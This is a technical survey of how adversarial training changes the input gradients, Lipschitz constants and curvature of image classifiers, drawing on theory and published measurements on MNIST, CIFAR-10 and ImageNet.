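# How adversarial training changes the smoothness of neural networks

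## Adversarial training and the measures of input smoothness

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to mislead. The network learns from copies of its training data that an attack has altered, within a fixed limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible. Researchers have applied the method mostly to image classifiers, and have often compared the resulting networks with ones trained on unaltered images. They have repeatedly found that the output of an adversarially trained network changes more gradually around a given image. The size of this difference, and whether it explains the resistance to attack, depend on how one defines smoothness.

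### Attacks, budgets and the training objective

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score, or logit, for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an altered copy of a correctly classified image that lies within a set distance of the original but is classified differently. This distance limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it is meaningful only with a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. An L∞ budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, while an L2 budget limits the Euclidean distance between the two images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, it is 4/255. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba,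 2024) lists an ImageNet model whose accuracy falls from 84.8% on unaltered images to 0% under attacks within this budget.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes how the loss, the error measure used in training, changes with each pixel value, then adjusts the image to raise the loss. If this takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back inside. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a one-step version that shifts every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss.

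Adversarial training puts such an attack inside the training loop. In the formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the goal is

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, S for the set of perturbations that the budget allows and L for the loss. The average E runs over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. In practice each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights in the ordinary way, using the altered images in place of the originals. PGD need not reach the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which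 suggests that better maxima are at least hard to find by following gradients. The procedure is expensive. With only three PGD steps per batch, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured about four times the running time of normal training.

A standard model is a network trained on unperturbed data. A robust model keeps much of its accuracy under attack, and its robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, and AutoAttack, now the common test, was developed to address this problem. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two attacks of different design. One of these two uses no gradients, so it can succeed under gradient masking, where gradients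 fail to lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist nearby. They tested more than 50 published classifiers and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two, with a drop of more than 10% for 13 models. High accuracy under AutoAttack still doesn't prove robustness to other attacks. In *RobustBench*, the public leaderboard built on the test, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) invite attacks tailored to individual models where AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness.

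The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen considerably since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against PGD. The most robust model that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists for the same L∞ budget reaches 75.28% against the stronger AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. Bunzel finds that robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget are still less accurate on unaltered images than standard models with the same or a similar architecture, by 7.6 percentage points on average.

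### Slope: input gradients and Lipschitz constants

The simplest measure of smoothness is the input gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss, or of a class score, with respect to each pixel value. Training instead uses the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. The large literature on "flat" and "sharp" solutions is about how the loss changes as the weights vary, and a network that is flat in that sense need not be smooth in its input. Only smoothness in the input directly describes how the network responds when somebody alters an image.

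For a small perturbation δ, the loss changes by roughly g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Which norm of g to use depends on which norm of δ is limited. If the L∞ norm of δ is limited to ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the sign of its derivative. This raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives, which is the L1 norm of g. In general, a limit on the Lp norm of δ corresponds to the Lq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Lq is called the dual norm of Lp, and L2 is its own dual.

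The choice of norm affects how sensitive a network appears. Suppose the loss has a derivative of 0.01 with respect to each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. The L2 norm of the gradient is then only 0.55, but the L1 norm is 30.7. An L∞ attack can change every pixel value at once, so the small effects add up, and a perturbation of 8/255 to each value raises the loss by about 0.96.

The local Lipschitz constant measures smoothness over the whole ball in which an attack can move an input, whereas a gradient describes a single point. It is the smallest number L for which the output change between any two points in the region is at most L times the distance between them. For a differentiable score on a ball, it equals the largest gradient norm in the ball, again using the dual norm. A global Lipschitz constant extends this bound to all possible inputs, but it is usually a poor guide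 to robustness. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) explain that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and switches sharply between them, so its global constant reflects only the sharp transitions, which may lie far from any data. In their experiments, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

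Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, note that computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard. Published numbers are therefore bounds or estimates. Certified methods, including theirs, return an upper bound on the true constant. Most comparisons of standard and robust models instead search for points where the network's output changes steeply. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, take ten PGD-like steps away from each test image, within the perturbation budget, to maximise the ratio of output change (in the L1 norm) to input change (in the L∞ norm), then average the ratios over the images. Such a search can miss the steepest point, so it can only underestimate the local Lipschitz constant, and a network whose gradients are a poor guide to steep points will look smoother than it is. Weng, Zhang and colleagues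 (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, sample gradients at random points in the ball around an input and use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to infer the largest. This method scales to ImageNet networks, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that it does not certify a bound either. Absolute values are not comparable across estimates that use different norms or regions, so only the ratio between two models measured the same way is informative.

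### Curvature

The input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to pairs of pixel values, measures how fast the slope of the loss changes around an image. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along different directions. When they are all near zero, the loss is close to linear around the image, and an attack that takes a single gradient step works nearly as well as one that takes many.

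Most image networks of the late 2010s used the ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Their scores are piecewise linear in the input, so the exact Hessian of a score is zero at almost every point, even when the gradient changes sharply between nearby points. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, therefore take the difference between the gradients at two points a small but finite distance h apart and divide it by h. The result depends on h, which sets the scale at which curvature is measured.

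The size of the Hessian depends on a function's scale as well as its shape, so multiplying a function by ten also multiplies its Hessian by ten. Robust models have small gradients, so one would expect them to have small Hessians even if they were no closer to linear. To separate the two effects, Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) proposed normalised curvature in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. This is the spectral norm of the Hessian (its largest eigenvalue in absolute value) divided by the sum of the gradient's L2 norm and a small constant that prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of that constant, rescaling the function does not change the ratio.

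### From slope to distance

Two further quantities link these measures to robustness. The logit margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and is positive when the network classifies the image correctly. The input margin is the distance from the image to the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. For a correctly classified image, this is the size of the smallest perturbation that fools the network, so robustness at budget ε means an input margin larger than ε. The size of any successful perturbation is an upper bound on the input margin. Establishing a lower bound requires showing that no perturbation below that size can fool the network.

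The Lipschitz constant supplies that argument. Let c be the correct class and j any other, and let d(x) be the score of c minus the score of j. Suppose d has Lipschitz constant L on a ball of radius R around the image x. Then for any perturbation δ inside the ball,

d(x + δ) ≥ d(x) − L‖δ‖

and the right-hand side stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than d(x)/L. Class j cannot overtake class c before then. Repeat this for every rival class, using the largest of the constants for L, and the result is

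input margin ≥ logit margin / L, provided that the quotient is at most R.

If the quotient exceeds R, the guarantee is only R, because the constant L may not hold outside the ball. A larger ball raises this limit but can also increase L, so Hein and Andriushchenko, who proved the bound in this local form, choose the radius that gives the best guarantee. The bound is exact for a linear classifier. L is the constant for the difference between two scores. The guarantee is weaker if only a constant for the whole list of scores is available. For L2 perturbations, Luo and colleagues derive an extra factor of √2 in the denominator in that case.

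A small L together with a large logit margin guarantees robustness, but a large L does not prove vulnerability, because the steepest direction may never lead to another class. The guarantee also requires a true upper bound on L. If L is only estimated by search, the quotient is a plausible guess at the distance.

### Why a smaller gradient is not enough

The bound's numerator, the logit margin, matters as much as its denominator. Suppose a classifier has one input x between 0 and 1 and two classes, where the first class has score k(x − 0.5) and the second always has score zero. The decision boundary is at x = 0.5 for any positive k. At x = 0.7, an input of the first class, the gradient is 10 and the margin is 2 if k = 10, while the gradient is 1 and the margin is 0.2 if k = 1. The margin divided by the gradient is 0.2 in both cases, which is also the exact distance to the boundary. The two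 classifiers are therefore equally robust, although the one with k = 1 is ten times smoother.

The gradient of the loss behaves more strangely still. These are the values at x = 0.7 with the logistic loss, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss on which most classifiers train:

| Score | Score gradient | Logit margin | Loss gradient (size) | Normalised curvature of the loss | Input margin |
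|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 10(x − 0.5) | 10 | 2 | 1.19 | 8.8 | 0.2 |
| 100(x − 0.5) | 100 | 20 | 0.0000002 | 100 | 0.2 |

The steepest score has by far the flattest loss, because the classifier is so confident that a small change in x hardly affects the error. Normalised curvature cancels a rescaling of the loss, but it does not fix the problem here, because k rescales the scores before they enter the loss, and the loss is not linear in them.

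Real networks show the same effect. Croce and Hein examined a published CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that nearly every entry of its loss gradient came out as zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. When they divided all the scores by a constant, the model's decisions stayed the same, but PGD assessed its robustness much more accurately. A smaller gradient in an adversarially trained network therefore does not by itself show that the network is more robust. One must also know how the logit margin changed, or measure the input margin or robust accuracy directly.

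### Cause or companion

If a robust model is smoother relative to its logit margin, the smoothness might still be a consequence of which image patterns the network relies on. A robust feature is a pattern that still predicts the label after a permitted perturbation, while a non-robust feature predicts it only on unperturbed data. Consider a linear score that depends on a faint pattern that shifts each pixel by just 0.01. For the pattern to add 1 to the score, the gradient needs an L1 norm of at least 100, and a perturbation budget of 8/255, about 0.031, is three times what is needed to erase the pattern. A bolder pattern that shifts each pixel by 0.2 can add 1 to the score with an L1 norm of 5, and the same budget then removes at most 0.16 of the 1. A network that moved from faint patterns to bold ones would therefore have smaller gradients and larger input margins even if nothing in its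 training penalised sensitivity.

Images of input gradients give some reason to take this possibility seriously. The gradients of standard models look like noise, whereas those of robust models tend to follow edges and other structure in the picture, a property known as gradient alignment with the image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked in 2018 whether the regularity of the loss was the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product of something more complicated, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues asked much the same question about small, edge-aligned gradients in 2024. Measurements on trained networks cannot settle the question, because both accounts predict a network that is smoother and more robust. Interventions might settle it. One experiment would impose smoothness without adversarial examples and test whether robustness appears, and another would change the features without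 targeting sensitivity and test whether smoothness appears.

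## What theory says adversarial training does to smoothness

Adversarial training minimizes the loss at the worst permitted perturbation of each image, with no explicit term for smoothness. A smoothness penalty appears when that loss is approximated using derivatives at the unperturbed image. This approximation suggests which kinds of smoothness the training should produce, but it can be very inaccurate.

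### Expanding the worst-case loss

As the previous section explained, the worst perturbation raises a nearly linear loss by ε times the dual norm of its input gradient g:

max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ε‖g‖q

To first order, adversarial training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the input gradient, weighted by the attack budget ε. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) derived a family of such penalties for different norms. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that training on an equal mix of original and attacked images, as some early work did, halves the weight to ε/2.

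Training averages the penalty over the training images. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, distinguish this average penalty from a penalty on the Lipschitz constant. A network can have a small average gradient and still be very steep at a few images or between images.

The second-order expansion adds the input Hessian H:

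L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

For an L2 budget, the loss can now rise by at most ε‖g‖ + ½ε²ν, where ν is the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed non-negative. It reaches this bound if the gradient points along the corresponding eigenvector. Curvature has a weight of ε²/2, so it matters more as the budget grows. The curvature term overtakes the gradient term once ν/‖g‖, essentially the normalised curvature, exceeds 2/ε. Only upward curvature counts, because downward curvature along δ weakens the attack.

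An L∞ budget is harder to analyse because, as *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) notes, maximising the quadratic expression over an L∞ ball is NP-hard. *SOAR* instead derives an upper bound by enclosing the ball in an L2 ball with √d times the radius, where d is the number of pixel values. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 becomes an L2 budget of 1.74. The larger ball includes many perturbations outside the original budget.

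Both expansions use derivatives at a single point. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms may dominate at realistic budgets, although the first-order term dominated in their own experiments. Ma and colleagues show how the approximation fails for a confident logistic classifier, whose loss is nearly flat at a correctly classified point but rises steeply further away. For the score 100(x − 0.5) from the previous section, at x = 0.7 with a budget of 0.3, the second-order expansion predicts a worst-case loss of about 0.000001. The true value is about 10, because the perturbation can move x to 0.4, where the score is −10.

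Adversarial training avoids this error as long as its attack succeeds, because it computes the loss at the perturbed point. A method that penalises derivatives at the original image is still subject to it, and a network can lower such a penalty just by becoming more confident. Ma and colleagues therefore compute their penalty at a nearby point, reached by a random shift and one gradient step within half the budget.

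### The exact result for linear models

No approximation is necessary for logistic regression, which applies the logistic loss to a linear score w·x + b. With labels y of +1 or −1, the margin is m = y(w·x + b). The worst L∞ perturbation lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁. The loss depends only on the margin and falls as the margin rises, so the worst-case loss is exactly

log(1 + exp(−(m − ε‖w‖₁)))

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this result and compared it with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Adversarial training subtracts the L1 norm from the margin inside the loss, so its effect fades once the margin is large, while the effect of weight decay does not. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, they successfully trained a small network on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25. When they instead applied L1 weight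 decay to the first layer, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, and the network got stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

Because the L1 norm is inside the loss, adversarial training also need not shrink the weights. Suppose that an image has a margin of 3 and ‖w‖₁ = 50. An attack with a budget of 8/255 reduces the margin by 1.57, which leaves a perturbed margin of 1.43 and a loss of 0.21. Doubling the weights and the bias doubles the perturbed margin, and the loss falls to 0.06. If ‖w‖₁ is 100 instead, the perturbed margin is −0.14, and doubling the weights and the bias raises the loss from 0.76 to 0.84. In a linear model, w is also the input gradient of the score, so adversarial training favours a gradient that is small relative to the margin. Once the model withstands the attack on all its training data, however, scaling up the weights and the bias keeps lowering the loss,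 even though the gradient grows.

Theorists still use this model. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies gradient descent on the same loss. It defines a robust maximum-margin direction for w as the direction with the largest margin on a dataset extended with every permitted perturbation. Fu and Wang (2026) also simplify the model in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, which studies training that perturbs embeddings, the vectors that represent pieces of text inside a language model. For a transformer with linear attention, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that falls as the training budget grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches a change in its input. The bound is lowest when these values are neither too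 large nor too small, so the smoothest embedding is not the most robust in this setting.

### TRADES and the change in the output

TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, has a separate term for smoothness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the error under attack into two parts: inputs that the classifier already gets wrong, and inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. They then replace each part with a differentiable loss:

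min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over δ in S of L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unperturbed image. The second compares the prediction for that image with the prediction for a perturbed copy, and penalises any large change, even when the original prediction was wrong. Because it does not involve the label, it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

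Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, expanded this second term. The published code measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The divergence has its minimum at δ = 0, so the first-order term vanishes and the leading term is quadratic. With two classes, it is roughly

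½ ε² p(1 − p) ‖∇s‖q²

where p is the probability of one class and s is the difference between the two logits. For any number of classes, Helland and VanHoudnos obtain a weighted penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every class probability with respect to every pixel value. Standard adversarial training penalises, to first order, only the derivatives of the correct class's probability. They also prove that a bound on the TRADES penalty throughout a region implies a bound on the Lipschitz constant of the class probabilities there. The logits can still be steep where the network is confident, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero.

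Smoothness in this sense is easy to achieve if accuracy does not matter. When Helland and VanHoudnos raised the weight of the second term to 10,000, the network classified every CIFAR-10 image as a ship. At moderate weights, the trade-off is gradual. Zhang and colleagues raised the weight, 1/λ, from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 in 2019. Accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

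### Curvature and the distance to the boundary

The expansions so far describe how much a perturbation of fixed size can raise the loss. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead ask how large a perturbation must be to change the prediction. They consider two classes and L2 perturbations, and assume that the loss is quadratic around the image. The prediction changes when the loss reaches a threshold t, which is log 2 for the logistic loss. Let c = t − L(x) be the increase in loss needed to change the prediction.

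A perturbation of length r raises a quadratic loss by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives a lower bound on the smallest successful perturbation r*:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

An attacker can also move straight along u, the eigenvector with the largest curvature, which raises the loss by |g·u|r + ½νr². This gives an upper bound of the same form, with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. The following values are for c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1:

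| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound if g·u = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.43 for a standard network and 0.90 after they fine-tuned the network on adversarial examples, so the bounds are tighter for the fine-tuned one.

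At zero curvature, the lower bound is c/‖g‖, which Finlay and colleagues also use as a first-order estimate of an image's vulnerability. Curvature reduces this bound, so a small gradient is only a partial defence. At ν = 4, reducing the gradient from 1 to 0 raises the bound only from 0.5 to 0.71. The formula also helps reconcile two claims about linearity. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues argue that near-linear behaviour around the data makes networks robust. A linear loss with a large gradient is easy to attack, but for a given gradient and gap, upward curvature makes the attack even easier.

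These are bounds for a quadratic approximation, and the real network may be less robust than the lower bound suggests. For example, the three logistic classifiers in the previous section's table all have an input margin of 0.2. With a single input, the upper and lower bounds coincide, and the formula gives 0.20, 0.23 and 259, in order of increasing steepness of the score. The theorem also holds the other quantities fixed while curvature varies, whereas training changes c, g and ν together. It therefore does not establish that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust, a claim that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested separately with a curvature penalty called CURE.

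### Can an accurate classifier be smooth?

If classes overlap or nearly touch, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues proved that, in principle, this is the only obstacle. They call a data distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For such data, there is a locally Lipschitz function whose classifier labels every input correctly and keeps that label under any perturbation smaller than r.

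The proof constructs the function directly. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and predict the class with the smallest value. If x belongs to class y, then f_y(x) is 0 and every other value is at least 2. By the triangle inequality, moving x by some distance changes its distance to any class by no more than that, so each f_i has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. A perturbation smaller than r therefore raises f_y to less than 1 and leaves every other value above 1, and the prediction stays the same.

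Yang and colleagues then checked whether real images satisfy the condition. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes is 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, while the condition requires about 0.062, twice the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. SVHN, a dataset of street-view digits, also meets the condition, with a minimum separation of 0.094 after removing three duplicate or very noisy examples.

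The theorem proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training will find it. The construction uses the distance from x to every possible member of a class, including images that nobody has collected, whereas a learner must infer the extent of each class from a finite sample. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy about 50 percentage points higher on its training images than on its test images. They concluded that poor generalisation partly explains why training falls short of the theorem. The theorem also does not imply that every robust classifier is smooth, since rescaling the f_i changes their smoothness without changing any prediction.

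### A model with one strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a distribution in which robustness reduces accuracy. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak. Each follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, a single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but the average of all of them has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.997% of the time. A classifier trained in the standard way therefore relies mainly on the weak features.

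An L∞ attack with ε = 0.08 can shift every weak feature by 0.08 against the label. Their average then has mean −0.04y, and a classifier that uses it is almost always wrong. The same attack cannot change the sign of the strong feature, which would require a shift of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces a trade-off between standard and robust accuracy in this setting. If ε is at least 2η and standard accuracy is at least 1 − a, robust accuracy is at most a·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

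The linear result from earlier explains what adversarial training does here. A positive weight w_i on a weak feature adds ηw_i to the average margin, but the attack takes away εw_i. When ε exceeds η, the feature costs more than it contributes. For a linear classifier with a budget of at least 2η, Tsipras and colleagues proved that adversarial training sets all the weak weights to zero. The table compares a classifier that uses only the weak features with one that uses only the strong feature, both with weights of L2 norm 1:

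| | Weak features only | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the input gradient | 100 | 1 |
| Typical margin | 4 | 1 |
| Typical L∞ distance to the boundary | 0.04 | 1 |
| Standard accuracy | 99.997% | 95% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.08 | 0.003% | 95% |

The L2 norm of the gradient is the same in both columns, but the L1 norm, which matters for an L∞ attack, differs by a factor of 100. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar but smaller change in linear classifiers that distinguish fives from sevens in MNIST. They report that adversarial training reduced the L1 norm of the weights from 41.08 to 13.69, and that the robust classifier ignored pixels whose correlation with the label fell below a threshold set by ε. These figures may be unreliable, because the same table lists a higher test accuracy under attack (74.65%) than without one (70.05%), which is impossible on the same images.

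In a linear model, the input gradient of the score is the weight vector, and the model uses a feature only if its weight is not zero. Dropping the weak features means setting their weights to zero, which also lowers the gradient norm, so the two can't be separated as causes of robustness. The gradient can also shrink without the loss of any useful feature if some weights don't help the model predict. Ma and colleagues describe a linear regression in which only one input varies. Ordinary training leaves the weights on the other inputs at their random starting values. The model fits the data perfectly, but an attacker can exploit those leftover weights, and an adversarial objective would shrink them.

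Yang and colleagues object that the toy distribution is unlike image data. Its classes overlap, because normal distributions are unbounded and the strong feature is sometimes wrong, whereas the classes in the image datasets they measured are separated. This is a good reason to doubt that the trade-off is inevitable for images, but it does not show that trained networks avoid weak features. Tsipras and colleagues had already noted that networks might rely on such features even where a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists.

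### Why deep networks may be different

The gradient of a deep network varies from point to point, unlike that of a linear score, which is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a deep network can be constant near each training point and still give different outputs at different training points, which a linear model cannot do. A deep network's smoothness and features can therefore change separately.

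Suppose that a network computes the average a of the 10,000 weak features and outputs −1 when a is below −0.01 and +1 when it is above 0.01, rising linearly in between. A linear classifier with the score a/0.04 uses the same features, has the same decision boundary and is equally vulnerable. The L1 norm of the linear classifier's gradient is 25 everywhere, while the network's is zero at almost every data point and 100 in the narrow band around the boundary. The network is therefore far smoother if smoothness is measured by gradients at the data, but four times steeper if it is measured by the local Lipschitz constant over a ball of radius 0.08, which reaches into the band.

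A deep network can thus be steep in different places, but it cannot be flat everywhere between two classes that it tells apart. If a pattern differs between the classes by a distance D, a classifier that relies on it can be robust only to budgets below D/2. Within that limit, a network could keep the pattern and become robust by moving the steep region away from the data, but for larger budgets it has to stop relying on the pattern. Whole CIFAR-10 images from different classes are more than three times as far apart as the usual budget requires, so the separation theorem allows a network to become robust by moving the steep region. The individual patterns that standard networks rely on may differ by much less, in which case adversarial training would have to change the features as well.

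## Measured input gradients and local Lipschitz estimates

Researchers have tested the theory on trained networks in two main ways. Some compute the input gradient at unaltered images, while others search the ball around each image for the steepest change in the network's output. Both quantities usually fall after adversarial training, by a factor of anywhere from 1.3 to more than 100. Much of this spread comes from differences in data, training budget and method of measurement. Part of the fall may come from a change in the scale of the outputs, which has no effect on robustness.

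### Loss gradients on ImageNet

In 2024 Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained ImageNet versions of the convolutional network ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer, Swin-B and Swin-L. They computed the L1 norm of the loss gradient, the relevant norm for an L∞ attack, on 10,000 validation images. They also ran a ten-step PGD attack and split the images by whether it succeeded.

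| Model | Training | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, 4/255) | Mean gradient norm | Mean where PGD fails | Mean where PGD succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | 0% | 3,013 | 0.030 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 35.0% | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B | Standard | 0% | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B | Adversarial | 56.2% | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L | Standard | 0% | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
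| Swin-L | Adversarial | 59.6% | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

The mean norm is 53 times smaller in the robust ResNet-50 than in the standard one, 104 times smaller in Swin-B and 71 times smaller in Swin-L. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the first-order approximation predicts that the worst perturbation within 4/255 raises the loss by about 47 for the standard ResNet-50 and by 0.9 for the robust one. All six models came from public collections, so the two versions of each architecture may differ in other training details, and adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

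Within each model, the gradient is much smaller where PGD fails than where it succeeds. However, the "succeeds" column also includes images that the model misclassifies before any attack, because the published averages add up only if those images are counted there. The robust Swin-B misclassifies 40.8% of images under PGD and 23.1% when they are unaltered. More than half of the images in its "succeeds" column were therefore already misclassified without an attack, so the difference between 11.0 and 75.9 is largely a difference between correct and incorrect predictions.

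### Why a fragile network can have a tiny gradient

PGD failed against the standard ResNet-50 on only 0.25% of the images, or about 25. The standard model's mean gradient norm on these images was 0.030, nearly 400 times smaller than the robust ResNet-50's mean on the images where it withstood PGD. AutoAttack nevertheless fooled the standard model on every image.

The logistic example in the first section showed that a confident classifier can have a flat loss and still be fragile. For networks with any number of classes, Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, use the chain rule to split the gradient of the cross-entropy loss into two factors:

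∇L = Σ_j (p_j − y_j) ∇z_j

Here z_j is the logit of class j, p_j is its predicted probability, and y_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With two classes, the size of the gradient is (1 − p)‖∇d‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and d is the logit margin. When a prediction is confident and correct, 1 − p is tiny, so the gradient can be small even if the logits are steep.

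Suppose the margin is 11.5, so 1 − p is about 0.00001, and the margin's gradient has an L1 norm of 3,000. The loss gradient then has an L1 norm of only 0.03. Yet if the logits are roughly linear, shifting each pixel value by 11.5/3,000, or about a quarter of the 4/255 budget, removes the whole margin.

The standard Swin models have much larger gradients on the images where PGD failed. Label smoothing, a common part of Swin training, may be the reason. It trains the network towards a probability p somewhat below 1 for the correct class, which keeps 1 − p from getting close to 0.

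The same factor helps explain why the adversarially trained Swin Transformer's gradient norms fall into two groups, one small and one large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues traced the split mainly to the images that the model misclassifies without any attack, nearly all of which have large gradients. For the same logit slope, an image with p = 0.1 has a loss gradient nine times larger than one with p = 0.9. But the factor doesn't always produce two groups, since a network trained with a gradient penalty had small gradients on many of the images it misclassified.

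### Searching for the steepest change

A gradient at the image itself can miss steep regions nearby. The search that Yang and colleagues use, outlined in the first section, looks within the perturbation budget for the point x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

where f(x) is the network's list of class scores. The search starts from a slightly displaced copy of the image, because the ratio is 0/0 at the image itself. It then takes ten steps as PGD does, but follows the gradient of the ratio instead of the gradient of the loss. Each step is one fifth of the budget, or 0.0062 on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues call the average ratio over the test images the empirical Lipschitz constant.

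Every comparison includes the original image x, whereas the true local Lipschitz constant covers all pairs of points in the ball. The ratio is therefore an average slope between x and x′, which can be lower than the slope in a narrow steep band between them. For example, the network from the end of the previous section outputs +1 or −1 except in a thin band around its decision boundary. From a typical data point, where the average of the weak features is 0.04, a shift of 0.05 takes the output from +1 to −1. The largest possible ratio is 2/0.05 = 40, although the gradient inside the band has a norm of 100. A gradient search may even return zero, because it starts where the output is flat and has no direction to follow.

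The table lists estimates by Yang and colleagues from 2020, with robust accuracy against ten-step PGD in brackets. For each dataset, they used the same architecture for the standard and robust networks. β is the weight on the second term of TRADES, written 1/λ in the previous section. Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones.

| Dataset and budget | Standard training | Adversarial training | TRADES (β = 6) |
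|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network, 0.1 | 67.3 (59.8%) | 8.8 (97.2%) | 2.9 (93.7%) |
| SVHN, 0.031 | 149.8 (2.7%) | 16.5 (54.2%) | 5.2 (58.1%) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 425.7 (0.0%) | 26.2 (43.5%) | 13.1 (48.6%) |
| Restricted ImageNet, 0.005 | 32,229 (7.9%) | 288 (82.3%) | 201 (82.1%) |

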